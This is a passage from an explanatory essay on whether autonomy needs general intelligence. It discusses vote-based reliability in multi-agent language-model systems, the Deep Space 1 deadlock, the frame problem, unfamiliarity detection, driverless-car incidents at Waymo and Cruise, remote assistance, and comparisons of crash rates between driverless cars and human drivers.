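Voting on each step works much better. The probability that at least two of three independent attempts are correct is 3 × 0.99² − 2 × 0.99³, or 99.97 per cent, so 1,000 such steps all succeed about 74 per cent of the time. With five attempts at each step, the figure rises to 99 per cent. But if all attempts share 1 per cent of their errors, the success rate with three attempts falls to about two-thirds, and adding more votes cannot raise it much above 90 per cent.

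*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading language models asked to write out the whole solution usually failed beyond five or six disks.

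Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate agent, which was a new call to a language model. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the previous move and the current positions of the disks. The agent had to return the next move and the resulting positions. The system repeated the call, counting each answer as a vote, until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It then passed the winning positions to the next agent.

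Why a lead of three is enough follows from a short argument. Suppose that each vote is correct with probability *p*, and that all the wrong votes go to one rival answer, which is the worst case. If the correct answer wins by *k* votes, the series of votes contains *n* + *k* correct votes and *n* wrong ones, for some *n*. Swapping every vote gives a series in which the wrong answer wins by *k*. Whatever *n* is, the swapped series is less probable by a factor of ((1 − *p*)/*p*)*ᵏ*. The correct answer therefore wins with probability

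1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)*ᵏ*).

Raising the chance of getting one step right to the power of the number of steps gives the chance of completing the job without error. If one vote in 1,000 is wrong, requiring a lead of two votes at each step gives a 35 per cent chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle, and a lead of three gives 99.9 per cent. Even if one vote in ten were wrong, a lead of eight would give about 98 per cent. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer jobs don't need many more votes per step.

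The system solved the puzzle without an error, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering. In a preliminary test, Meyerson and colleagues had run this model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, and it got no step wrong both times. In the full run, however, one step took 18 rounds of voting, and with more permissive settings, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would have been if the errors were independent. The team reduced these shared errors by discarding any answer that was very long or wrongly formatted, without trying to correct the format, since both were signs that the model had gone wrong.

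Several features of the puzzle made this possible. An agent needs only the current positions, the previous move and the strategy, so nothing important is lost between steps. Each step has one correct answer, and a computer can check exactly whether two answers match. Nearly all the steps are equally easy, and the system can vote as often as it likes before moving a disk. People also supplied the strategy, although Meyerson and colleagues note that language models most often suggest the same one when they aren't given one. An ordinary program of a few lines could solve the puzzle, but the researchers wanted to test whether unreliable parts could carry out a long plan reliably.

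They distinguish this execution of a plan from the insight needed to find one, and accept that it may not be possible to break some important problems into small steps. Voting does little to help when every voter lacks the necessary insight. They report promising early results from a version that divides up the problem by itself, but only for multiplying large numbers, where the right way to divide the problem is well known.

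Dividing larger jobs like this, if it could be done, would have benefits besides accuracy. An agent that handles only one small step has little information and little power to do harm, and people can audit it more easily. GPT-4.1 mini is a broadly trained model, but each copy in this system does one narrow job.

### Teams of language-model agents

Most teams of agents work more like an office than an assembly line. One agent might write a program while another tests it and a third manages both, and they communicate in ordinary language. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues collected records of 1,642 runs from seven popular frameworks for building such teams. The teams failed on 41 to 86.7 per cent of their tasks, depending on the framework.

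Cemri and colleagues sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups. Some came from the system's design, such as giving work to the wrong agent. Others came from misunderstandings between agents, and the rest from poor checking of results. The researchers concluded that better models alone would not remove all these failures, because even a group of capable people can fail badly if it is poorly organised. This suggests that a lack of intelligence is not the only obstacle to trustworthy autonomy. But the study used models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and counting the failures of a group of agents does not show whether a single agent would have done better.

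In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team under the same overall limit on computation. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and organisation, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks. In a centralised team, one agent divided the work and checked the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debated, and a hybrid team did some of both. In an independent team, the agents worked alone and the system joined their answers together.

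| Task | Single agent | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | up to 63% (centralised) |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 17% (independent) to 35% (hybrid) |
| Repairing software | 52% | 44% (independent) to 51% (hybrid) |

Averaged over all tasks and types of team, using a team changed performance by −0.3 per cent in relative terms, but results ranged from a gain of 81 per cent to a loss of 70 per cent. In the financial tasks, one agent could study regulatory news while others read company filings or assessed a firm's operations, and the central agent combined their findings. In the Minecraft tasks, each action depended on the one before. A single agent could make a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the wall. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see,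 and it spent much of its budget on messages.

The results for software repair are weaker evidence, because Kim and colleagues used only 20 problems for each combination. They also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, but this figure estimates the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the records of the runs. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents. The independent teams did not vote, so their poor results are weak evidence about the method that Meyerson and colleagues used. Kim and colleagues also held the amount of computation fixed, while Meyerson and colleagues repeated every step at least three times to improve reliability.

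Teams of agents tended to lose their advantage on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. As models improve, single agents will probably exceed that rate on more tasks, and dividing the work will then improve average performance less. But 45 per cent is a very low success rate for a dangerous task. A safety-critical machine may still need separate parts for checking, even if one broad model would do better on average.

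The later paper *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how teams of agents failed when estimating probabilities for prediction markets. In one case, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In another, the agents criticised each other's views and abandoned a correct minority opinion under pressure to agree. Discussion can thus create the shared errors that make voting useless. In the Hanoi experiment, by contrast, the agents never saw each other's votes.

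Messages between agents can also fail for trivial reasons. *MASLab* (2025) examined a framework in which a model had to propose the members of a team in a fixed format. On a set of mathematics problems, formatting errors caused 57 per cent of the failed runs, and wrong answers caused the rest. This was an extreme case, selected for closer study, and it involved a fairly small model. Still, engineers cannot simply abandon strict formats, because they need them to check messages automatically.

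Researchers do not yet have a reliable estimate of how common such failures are in practice. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies them in detail but includes only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it cannot show how often a team makes the same mistakes and still succeeds. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building web applications used the least text per agent when they had about eight members, but this measures efficiency rather than correctness. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes dividing work into small steps and having several agents agree on each one, which should help most when the steps resemble moves in a puzzle.

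### Deadlocks between correct parts

The four cars that wait for each other at a four-way stop are a different problem, because none of them has failed. If all four arrive together and each gives way to the car on its right, none of them can go. With three cars, one has nobody on its right and can go first. Engineers could therefore test the software with one, two and three cars, find no fault, and miss the deadlock. A safety monitor would not intervene either, since a stationary car stays within every limit on speed and distance.

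If each car waits for a random time before going, one will usually move first and end the deadlock. The more obvious repair is to have each car wait five seconds, but all four would then move off together, brake for each other and wait another five seconds. A designer has to consider all four cars at once to discover that the random wait is better.

Sifakis and Harel doubt that engineers can prove the absence of such problems in large autonomous systems. Proof methods that work for a fixed set of parts fail when the number of parts can vary, because no general procedure is then certain to reach an answer, even if each part is simple. Road traffic is such a system, as cars continually join and leave it.

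In May 1999, a deadlock occurred inside a single machine, the spacecraft Deep Space 1, while NASA software called Remote Agent was controlling it. One part of the software planned the spacecraft's activities, another carried out the plans, and a third diagnosed faults. About a day into the experiment, controllers on Earth noticed that the software had not switched off the main engine as planned.

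The cause was the timing of two processes in the part that carried out the plans. One process checked for new information, found none, and went to sleep until a signal woke it. The other sent its signal between the check and the sleep, so the signal was lost and each process waited for the other. This timing was so unlikely that the failure had never happened in tests on the ground.

Havelund, Lowry and colleagues (2000) report in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that NASA researchers had already found the same kind of error in 1997. They used a model checker, a program that systematically explores the different orders in which processes can act, and found five errors in another section of the software. Nobody had applied the model checker to the section that failed in space. After the failure, the controllers stopped the experiment, restarted it with a new plan,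 and met its remaining objectives within days.

A cleverer planner would not have prevented this deadlock, because the plan was correct but the software failed to carry it out. General intelligence did help afterwards, when people on Earth noticed the engine was still running and worked out why. A simple timer could also have detected that the engine had run too long, if someone had thought to include one.

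### When composition improves reliability

Four conditions determine whether building a machine from separate parts makes it more dependable. The million-step puzzle meets them much better than a driverless car does.

| Condition | Million-step puzzle | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| Errors can be caught before they do harm | Agents vote before every move | Usually, but not when a danger appears at the last moment |
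| Backups fail for different reasons | Mostly, after the system discards suspicious answers | Sensors differ, but the training data and planner may not |
| Each part receives what it needs | The strategy, previous move and positions are enough | Perception may omit a detail that matters |
| The parts work together without blocking each other | Only one agent acts at a time | Many road users act at once, and their number keeps changing |

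Engineers can reduce the risk of combined failures in a self-driving car. They can make it slow down near parked vehicles to give it more time to correct an error, choose sensors with different weaknesses, pass richer information between stages, and simulate junctions with many cars. None of these measures requires the car to have general intelligence. But they work best against failures that someone has already imagined, and a scene new to every network in the car may defeat them all at once.

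## Situations the designers did not foresee

Harel and colleagues describe a valet-parking robot. If it failed to detect a child on the back seat, it could park the car perfectly and still cause a death. They also ask how the robot would react if somebody ran after it, shouting at it to stop.

Designers can add a sensor and a rule for a child locked in a car, but they would then need other rules for a dog under the car, an engine left running in a closed garage and medicine that will spoil in the heat. A human attendant could handle most of these cases without instructions, because the attendant knows that small children can't let themselves out, that exhaust gas is poisonous, and that a person who chases a car usually wants it back.

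### The argument from the open world

Examples like these lead to a general argument that autonomy needs general intelligence. It has four premises:

1. The open world keeps producing situations that no designer listed and no training data contained.
2. To handle such a situation safely, a machine needs background knowledge about people, things and what people are trying to do.
3. This knowledge has no natural boundary, because almost any everyday fact can matter somewhere.
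4. A machine that could apply such unbounded knowledge to unfamiliar situations would be generally intelligent.

If all four are true, no narrow machine can act safely in the open world without help.

The first premise is hard to deny, and engineers can estimate how often new situations will occur. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The chance that the next observation is of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. Suppose a fleet's records of 200 million miles contain 2,000 kinds of event that happened only once. The cars should then meet a new kind about once in 100,000 miles. A private motorist would meet one about every eight years, but a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's does, would meet about 40 every week.

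The figure of 2,000 is invented, and the real one would depend on how finely engineers sort the events. The method also assumes the world stays the same, so it would not have predicted the arrival of electric scooters. Still, it shows why operators of a large fleet should expect novel events.

### The frame problem

In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a difficulty in having machines reason about actions in formal logic, and it supports the third premise. Designers can write a rule that driving a car changes its position, but the machine can't conclude from this rule that everything else stays the same, such as the car's color or the open garage door. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts that might change, designers could need nearly 100,000 extra statements about what each action leaves unchanged. McCarthy and Hayes called this the frame problem.

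Logicians have largely solved this version. In 1991, Raymond Reiter showed that designers could write one statement for each fact, listing everything that can change it, and have the machine assume that nothing else can. That reduces the 100,000 statements to 1,000.

Philosophers are more interested in a wider version, which concerns relevance. In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), Daniel Dennett imagined a robot whose spare battery is in a room, on a wagon that also holds a time bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon, and the bomb comes with it. The designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions, and it is still proving that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls when the bomb goes off. A third robot, designed to ignore irrelevant consequences, stands outside the room identifying thousands of them to ignore.

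Reiter's method doesn't solve this, because the designers must already know which facts to include. In the garage, the temperature inside a parked car matters only if something in the car is alive or perishable. Sifakis calls this difficulty the framing problem.

Trained networks avoid part of this problem. Training tunes them to respond to the features that mattered in past examples, so they don't examine facts one by one. This works well while new scenes resemble those examples, but the argument from the open world is about scenes that don't.

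### Common sense and "AI-complete" problems

Some researchers call driving "AI-complete", meaning that nobody could fully solve it without also solving the rest of artificial intelligence. They borrowed the term from the theory of computation, where a fast method for any "NP-complete" problem would provide fast methods for a whole class of others. Mathematicians have proved this by showing how to translate the problems into each other, but nobody has proved anything comparable about driving. The informal argument is that a driver will eventually have to read a handwritten sign, follow a police officer's explanation, or judge whether two children arguing at the kerb are about to run.

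This is a good reason to think that a perfect driver would need very broad abilities. However, a method for an NP-complete problem has to give the right answer every time, while a taxi can slow down, turn round or refuse the trip. Human drivers don't solve every case either. A tourist who can't read the local language may still drive safely past a sign he doesn't understand.

In *Rebooting AI* (2019), Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis argue that AI does well in closed worlds with fixed rules, such as board games, but that machines need common sense before people can trust them in open ones. They would start building that common sense with a basic grasp of time, space and causality. In *Machines like Us* (2022), Ronald Brachman and Hector Levesque define common sense as the ability to use ordinary, everyday knowledge to achieve ordinary, practical goals. They imagine a self-driving car that is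 on its way to collect groceries when it comes to a traffic light stuck on red. The car drives expertly but waits indefinitely, while a person would soon realise that the light is broken and find a way round.

An engineer could fix that car with a timer and a rule for broken lights. Brachman and Levesque could reply that the engineer only knows to write the rule because they thought of the example. The same exchange would follow any other example, since designers can write a rule for every situation that somebody has described, and the argument concerns those that nobody has. Imagined cases therefore can't settle the matter, and the failures of real cars are better evidence. (Both books also predate today's broadly trained models, which may supply some of the missing background knowledge.)

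### Recognising that one is lost

People who think narrow parts are enough can reject the second premise by arguing that a machine only has to get through an unfamiliar situation without serious harm, not resolve it. Designers can restrict the operating domain to make such situations rarer, have the machine detect them, give it a safe fallback, and let it ask a person what to do next.

In the garage, a sensor could check for anything warm or moving in or under the car. If it found something, the robot would stop, leave the doors unlocked and call an attendant. The same procedure would work for a child, a dog or a sleeping passenger, so the robot would not need to distinguish between them.

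Recognising that a situation is unfamiliar can take much less knowledge than understanding it. Someone who knows English well can tell that a page is in another language without knowing anything about that language. Similarly, a detector for unfamiliar driving situations needs a good model only of ordinary driving, for which engineers have plenty of data.

The simplest detectors use the network's confidence. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel reported in 2017 that image classifiers tend to be less confident about pictures that they misclassify or that differ from their training data. Engineers can also train several networks separately and treat disagreement between them as a warning. A third method is to train a model to estimate how probable each image is, with an alarm when the probability is low.

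### Where the detectors fail

The third method can fail badly. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained such models on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested them on pictures of house numbers. The models assigned higher probability to the house numbers than to the kind of photograph they had been trained on. A model can evidently assign high probability to an image of something completely new.

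The child in the parked car is a harder case because nothing in the picture is strange. Children sit in back seats and cars enter garages every day. The danger arises because the parent has walked away, and a detector can only register this as unusual if it keeps track of who is looking after the child. That requires some of the background knowledge the detector was meant to do without.

False alarms also limit how useful detectors are. Suppose that one scene in 100,000 requires help, and that a detector catches 99 per cent of these but also flags one ordinary scene in 1,000. In a million scenes, it will catch about ten real problems and raise about 1,000 false alarms. A car that stopped at every alarm would be a nuisance and sometimes a danger. If it asked a person each time, that person would soon tell it to carry on out of habit.

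A car can correctly detect a hazard and still respond wrongly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected a flooded stretch of a 40-mile-an-hour road that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove into it. According to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, as an interim remedy, narrowed their operating domain to exclude more of the conditions in which fast roads might flood. But several cars ran into floodwater in Atlanta a month later, and Waymo suspended its service there. Excluding floods from the operating domain protects a car only if people or software can predict where flooding will occur.

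### A fallback that made a crash worse

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked hard but struck her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour.

The engineering firm Exponent investigated the crash for Cruise's lawyers. It found that the software had lost track of the woman and wrongly classified the impact as a collision with the side of the car. After a minor side collision, moving out of traffic is a sensible fallback. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised the car had hit something and not driven on without checking.

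The missing knowledge was the very basic fact that a person who was in front of the car a moment ago, and has not reappeared elsewhere, may be under it. An unfamiliarity detector would probably not have helped, because the software had classified the crash as a familiar type and had a standard response for it.

Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay where they were after more kinds of collision. The change added a specific rule but didn't give the cars a general understanding of where people go when they disappear from view. Cruise estimated that without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. For a fleet as busy as Waymo's is now, that would be once every two and a half to 25 weeks. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the taxis in December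 2024, before they had carried the public without a driver again, so nobody found out how well the change worked in regular service.

### School buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's designers knew this simple rule, but several of the company's cars passed such buses. Waymo then recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 such incidents since the start of the school year, at least five of them after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem.

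In another case, a federal investigation found that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven driverless-vehicle companies, cites the investigation.

Waymo's fixes in Austin were specific to school buses, and at first they didn't work reliably. The cars seem to have failed more because they applied an existing rule inconsistently than because they lacked a deep understanding of schools or children. General intelligence would not guarantee consistency, since human drivers know what a school bus is and some still pass one illegally.

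### Closed freeways

Waymo's trouble with roadworks is better evidence for the argument from the open world. Waymo describes the incidents in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. On six occasions in April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo then stopped freeway service in all its markets.

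The filing gives two causes. Sometimes the software failed to recognise the construction zone, and sometimes it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The second is a failure of goal management, because in those cases the software wrongly ranked avoiding another hazard above staying out of a closed lane.

Waymo improved its cars' ability to recognize construction zones and gave those zones higher priority. It also made the cars slow down whenever they detected that they might be in one, which is a more general form of caution because it doesn't require certainty. Staff improved the information about planned closures and gained more ways to help a car that had entered one. Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported that passengers began getting freeway rides again in late July.

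The repair did not last. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that the next day another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles holding back traffic on a freeway in San Francisco. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from all the state's freeways. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the ban will remain until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

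A person who understood why the patrol cars were driving slowly across the lanes would have stayed behind them. To a driver without that understanding, they may look like slow traffic to overtake. Workers set out cones differently at every site, but a driver who knows that the cones are there to keep cars away from the workers will not look for a gap between them. Rules about how cones and patrol cars look can cover many arrangements and still fail to cover a new one.

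Even so, the failures were a small share of the total. Waymo said in May that its cars passed through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, though it didn't say how many of these were on freeways. The ban also shows a remedy other than more intelligence, which is to keep the cars off the roads they can't handle. This protects the workers but makes the service slower and less useful.

People had identified roadworks, flooding and school buses as problems for driverless cars before the cars failed to handle them. In 2020, Harel and colleagues listed poorly marked diversions and flooding among the things that people handle routinely and driverless cars do not. The designers didn't foresee the particular arrangement of cones or depth of water. This weakens the claim that the main danger is from bizarre events that nobody could imagine, but it also means that adding a category to a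 list of foreseen situations solves less of the problem than it seems to.

### People as the source of general intelligence

When a Waymo car can't interpret a scene, it can request advice from a remote assistant. NDTV's *Waymo Reveals Its Driverless Cars Are "Guided" By Remote Workers In Philippines* notes that the company has compared this to phoning a friend. The software continues to drive and may reject the advice. Tesla's remote staff can also drive the car themselves, at up to 10 miles an hour. Both systems supplement narrow software with people's general intelligence.

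Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the most recent published staffing figures. As of 17 February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. About half the assistants work in the Philippines. The website Human Progress cites the ratio as proof that the cars handle the vast majority of situations by themselves. It adds that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars but have since relaxed the requirement.

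The ratio rules out continuous remote driving, but it is weaker evidence of how often the cars need help. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, during which Waymo's cars give over 400,000 rides and drive over 4 million miles. That leaves at most about 1.8 minutes of human attention per ride. If a typical request took 30 seconds, the staff could answer about one for every three miles driven. The cars may need help far less often than that, but the staffing figures aren't enough to establish it.

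Companies could settle this by publishing the number of requests. Senator Markey asked seven companies for it, and all of them refused. The last such figure seems to be from Cruise, which confirmed in November 2023 that its cars received human help every four to five miles. At the time, it had one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars.

Remote help has weaknesses besides its cost. The car has to recognise that it needs help, which the Cruise car failed to do, and it has to ask a useful question. Blaze Media's *Waymo denies overseas 'response agents' secretly operate its driverless taxis* (2026) quotes a Waymo spokesperson as saying that assistants generally answer multiple-choice questions from the car. If the designers didn't foresee the situation, the right answer may not be among the choices.

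The companies told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. A car may well be able to do this when a solid obstacle blocks the suggested path. But if a car could reliably detect a wrong interpretation of a scene, it would hardly need to request one. The car that followed wrong information past the school bus failed to detect the error.

Signal delay also limits remote assistance. Waymo puts the median one-way delay at 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 3.5 metres in the quarter of a second a signal takes to reach the Philippines, and the assistant still has to look, think and reply.

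Sometimes people are intelligent enough to solve a problem but can't do it from a distance. The Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026) describes a man who slept in a Waymo for nearly an hour after his six-minute trip had ended. A remote assistant tried repeatedly to wake him through the speakers and finally called the emergency services. Austin recorded 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months there, and only about 3 per cent ended with a trip to hospital. A taxi driver would have shaken the passenger by the shoulder, but even a more intelligent car could not have done that without an arm.

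### When a whole city asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars were already programmed to treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, and Waymo later reported that the cars had crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent a request for a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to proceed. So many requests came in at once that the assistants fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. People had to move more than 60 of the cars, some of which had blocked emergency crews.

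An imaginary example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 70 assistants each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. If each of 3,000 cars normally asks once an hour, the assistants receive only 50 requests a minute and there is hardly any wait. Then the traffic lights fail in a city with 600 of the cars. Each car there reaches a dark junction after every three minutes of driving and asks for confirmation, which would add 200 requests a minute to the 40 from other cities. The queue grows until so many cars are waiting that new requests fall to 140 a minute. By then, each car waits nearly three minutes for its answer, and about half of the 600 are blocking a junction at any moment.

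The staffing ratio works only if cars need help at different times. The same assumption of independence makes two backups seem safer than they are. In the example, the company would need at least 120 assistants instead of 70 to answer every request promptly, and most of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day.

Waymo chose to reduce how often its cars need confirmation to cross dark junctions, and said it would do this by giving them information about power cuts. The cars' software already covered how to respond to a dark traffic light, but it had no way to determine that the whole district had lost power and that dark lights were therefore to be expected. A person can make that connection without special instructions, but Waymo had to build it in as a specific feature.

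An operator could also have one person decide for the whole fleet, for example that every car in the district should treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops until further notice. This would replace hundreds of questions with one, but if that person were wrong, hundreds of cars would make the same mistake.

Some failures would leave the cars unable to get help from remote staff. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* reports that a system malfunction in Wuhan, China, stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the middle of the road. Several of the companies that replied to Senator Markey design their cars to reach a safe state if they lose contact with remote staff, typically by pulling over. That is reasonable for one car on a street with an empty kerb, but if a mobile network failed across a city, hundreds of cars would look for a place to stop at the same time, and emergency vehicles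 might need the same streets.

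## What the crash record of driverless cars shows

To judge whether driverless cars are dangerous, it helps to compare how often they and human drivers hurt someone over the same distance. A list of the cars' mistakes is not enough, because human drivers also pass stopped school buses and drive into floodwater. Among the driverless-taxi companies, only Waymo has published the mileage needed for this comparison.

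### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's latest figures run to the end of June 2026 and cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They had 95 per cent fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or a death. Both comparisons count every crash, whoever was at fault.

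Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020, and three serious ones where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few serious crashes, worse luck might have brought the reduction in them nearer to 85 per cent, but luck can't plausibly explain the whole difference. The rates have also held steady as the fleet has grown. Three months and 50 million miles earlier, Waymo (2026) reported reductions of 82 per cent in injury crashes and 94 per cent in serious ones.

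The cars avoid some kinds of crash much better than others. They had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against an expected 404, and 88 rear-end crashes, against an expected 169. Most of these were probably other drivers' mistakes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 more somebody hit it from another direction.

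### Building a human benchmark

Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven too little for a comparison, and gives more weight to the districts where they drive most. These tend to be dense and to have more crashes per mile, so the weighting raises the human rate.

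The benchmark also has to count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo's record covers only its own cars, like the record of one of these drivers, so comparing it with the rate of one crash in 200 miles would make its cars look twice as dangerous as they are. In the United States in 2022, police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles.

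Unreported crashes are a bigger difficulty. Waymo must report even small collisions to the federal regulator. In 41 per cent of those it has reported, excluding crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile an hour. Human drivers often settle such collisions privately or drive off. The regulator estimates that police never hear of about 60 per cent of crashes that only damage property and 32 per cent of those that injure someone. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate, counting about 100 injury crashes for every 68 in police records. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 instead of 3.8, and Waymo's reduction would be 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags.

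### The insurers' study

A company that chooses its own benchmark could choose a flattering one. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made a separate comparison using a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint submitted to a journal, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) left the human figures as the police recorded them and instead removed the minor crashes from the driverless cars' record.

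The researchers began with 1,692 federal records from 2021 to 2024, covering all companies. Many were duplicates, and others described incidents on private property, cars that a person was driving, or events that were hardly crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car. Removing these left 736 crashes, 488 of them involving Waymo. The researchers read the description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered yes or maybe for 159, and 64 of these involved a Waymo with no human driver.

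Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million driverless miles in that time, a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles. The human rate was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68 per cent lower, or between 60 and 75 per cent lower allowing for the margin of error. The method is subjective, and the companies wrote the crash descriptions and blacked out parts of many. But it probably understates Waymo's advantage, because the researchers counted every crash that a reasonable person might report, while the human figures include only crashes that people reported.

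The result varied widely between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 per cent higher according to the paper and 4 per cent higher according to the IIHS press release, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The Austin figure means almost nothing because it comes from two crashes in about half a million miles. With one crash fewer, Waymo's rate there would have been almost 50 per cent lower than the human rate.

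San Francisco is more interesting. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the smaller reduction there may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable, and the study's own numbers support this. More than half of the human crashes on record in the San Francisco area injured someone, compared with fewer than a third in Phoenix. Drivers in San Francisco are unlikely to have so few minor collisions, so the records probably omit many of them. If one compares only crashes with injuries, the cities look more alike:

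| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's comparison, to June 2026 | IIHS comparison, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 against 1.95 (71% fewer) | 0.25 against 1.33 (81% fewer) |
| San Francisco | 0.67 against 6.71 (90% fewer) | 0.31 against 1.27 (76% fewer) |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 against 2.49 (65% fewer) | 0.39 against 1.73 (77% fewer) |
| All areas studied | 0.67 against 3.77 (82% fewer) | 0.28 against 1.49 (81% fewer) |

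The two crash rates for human drivers in San Francisco differ by a factor of five. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of this. Geography probably explains most of the rest, because Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets its cars use, while Teoh and colleagues included Oakland and other surrounding areas. The 90 per cent figure for San Francisco depends heavily on that weighting.

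The overall reductions nevertheless agree almost exactly, because the IIHS researchers counted fewer crashes for both Waymo and human drivers. The comparison least favourable to Waymo sets its own fuller count of 0.67 against the lower human rate of 1.49. This is unfair to Waymo, because its count includes minor injuries that nobody would have reported to the police, but its cars still have 55 per cent fewer injury crashes. These cars therefore very probably injure people less often than human drivers do on the same kinds of street.

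### Three fatal crashes

By November 2026, press and federal reports had described three deaths in crashes involving a driverless Waymo. According to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them.

The first was in San Francisco on 19 January 2025. A Tesla travelling at about 98 miles an hour hit several vehicles waiting at a red light, including an empty Waymo. The crash killed a 27-year-old man, according to *Waymo Crash Data*, a page by the law firm DAM Firm.

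In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Arizona ran into the back of a Waymo and fell into the road, where a passing car hit him and drove away. This account, in the Arizona Daily Star's *Data*, comes from the federal crash report.

The third death was in Dallas in August 2026. FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo* cites police as saying that a man was crossing the street outside a crosswalk when a human driver hit him and pushed him into an oncoming Waymo. The Waymo was empty and had slowed down, according to *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026). The collision began much like the one that ended Cruise's service, but police said this time the driverless car stopped.

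### How many miles would show a low death rate?

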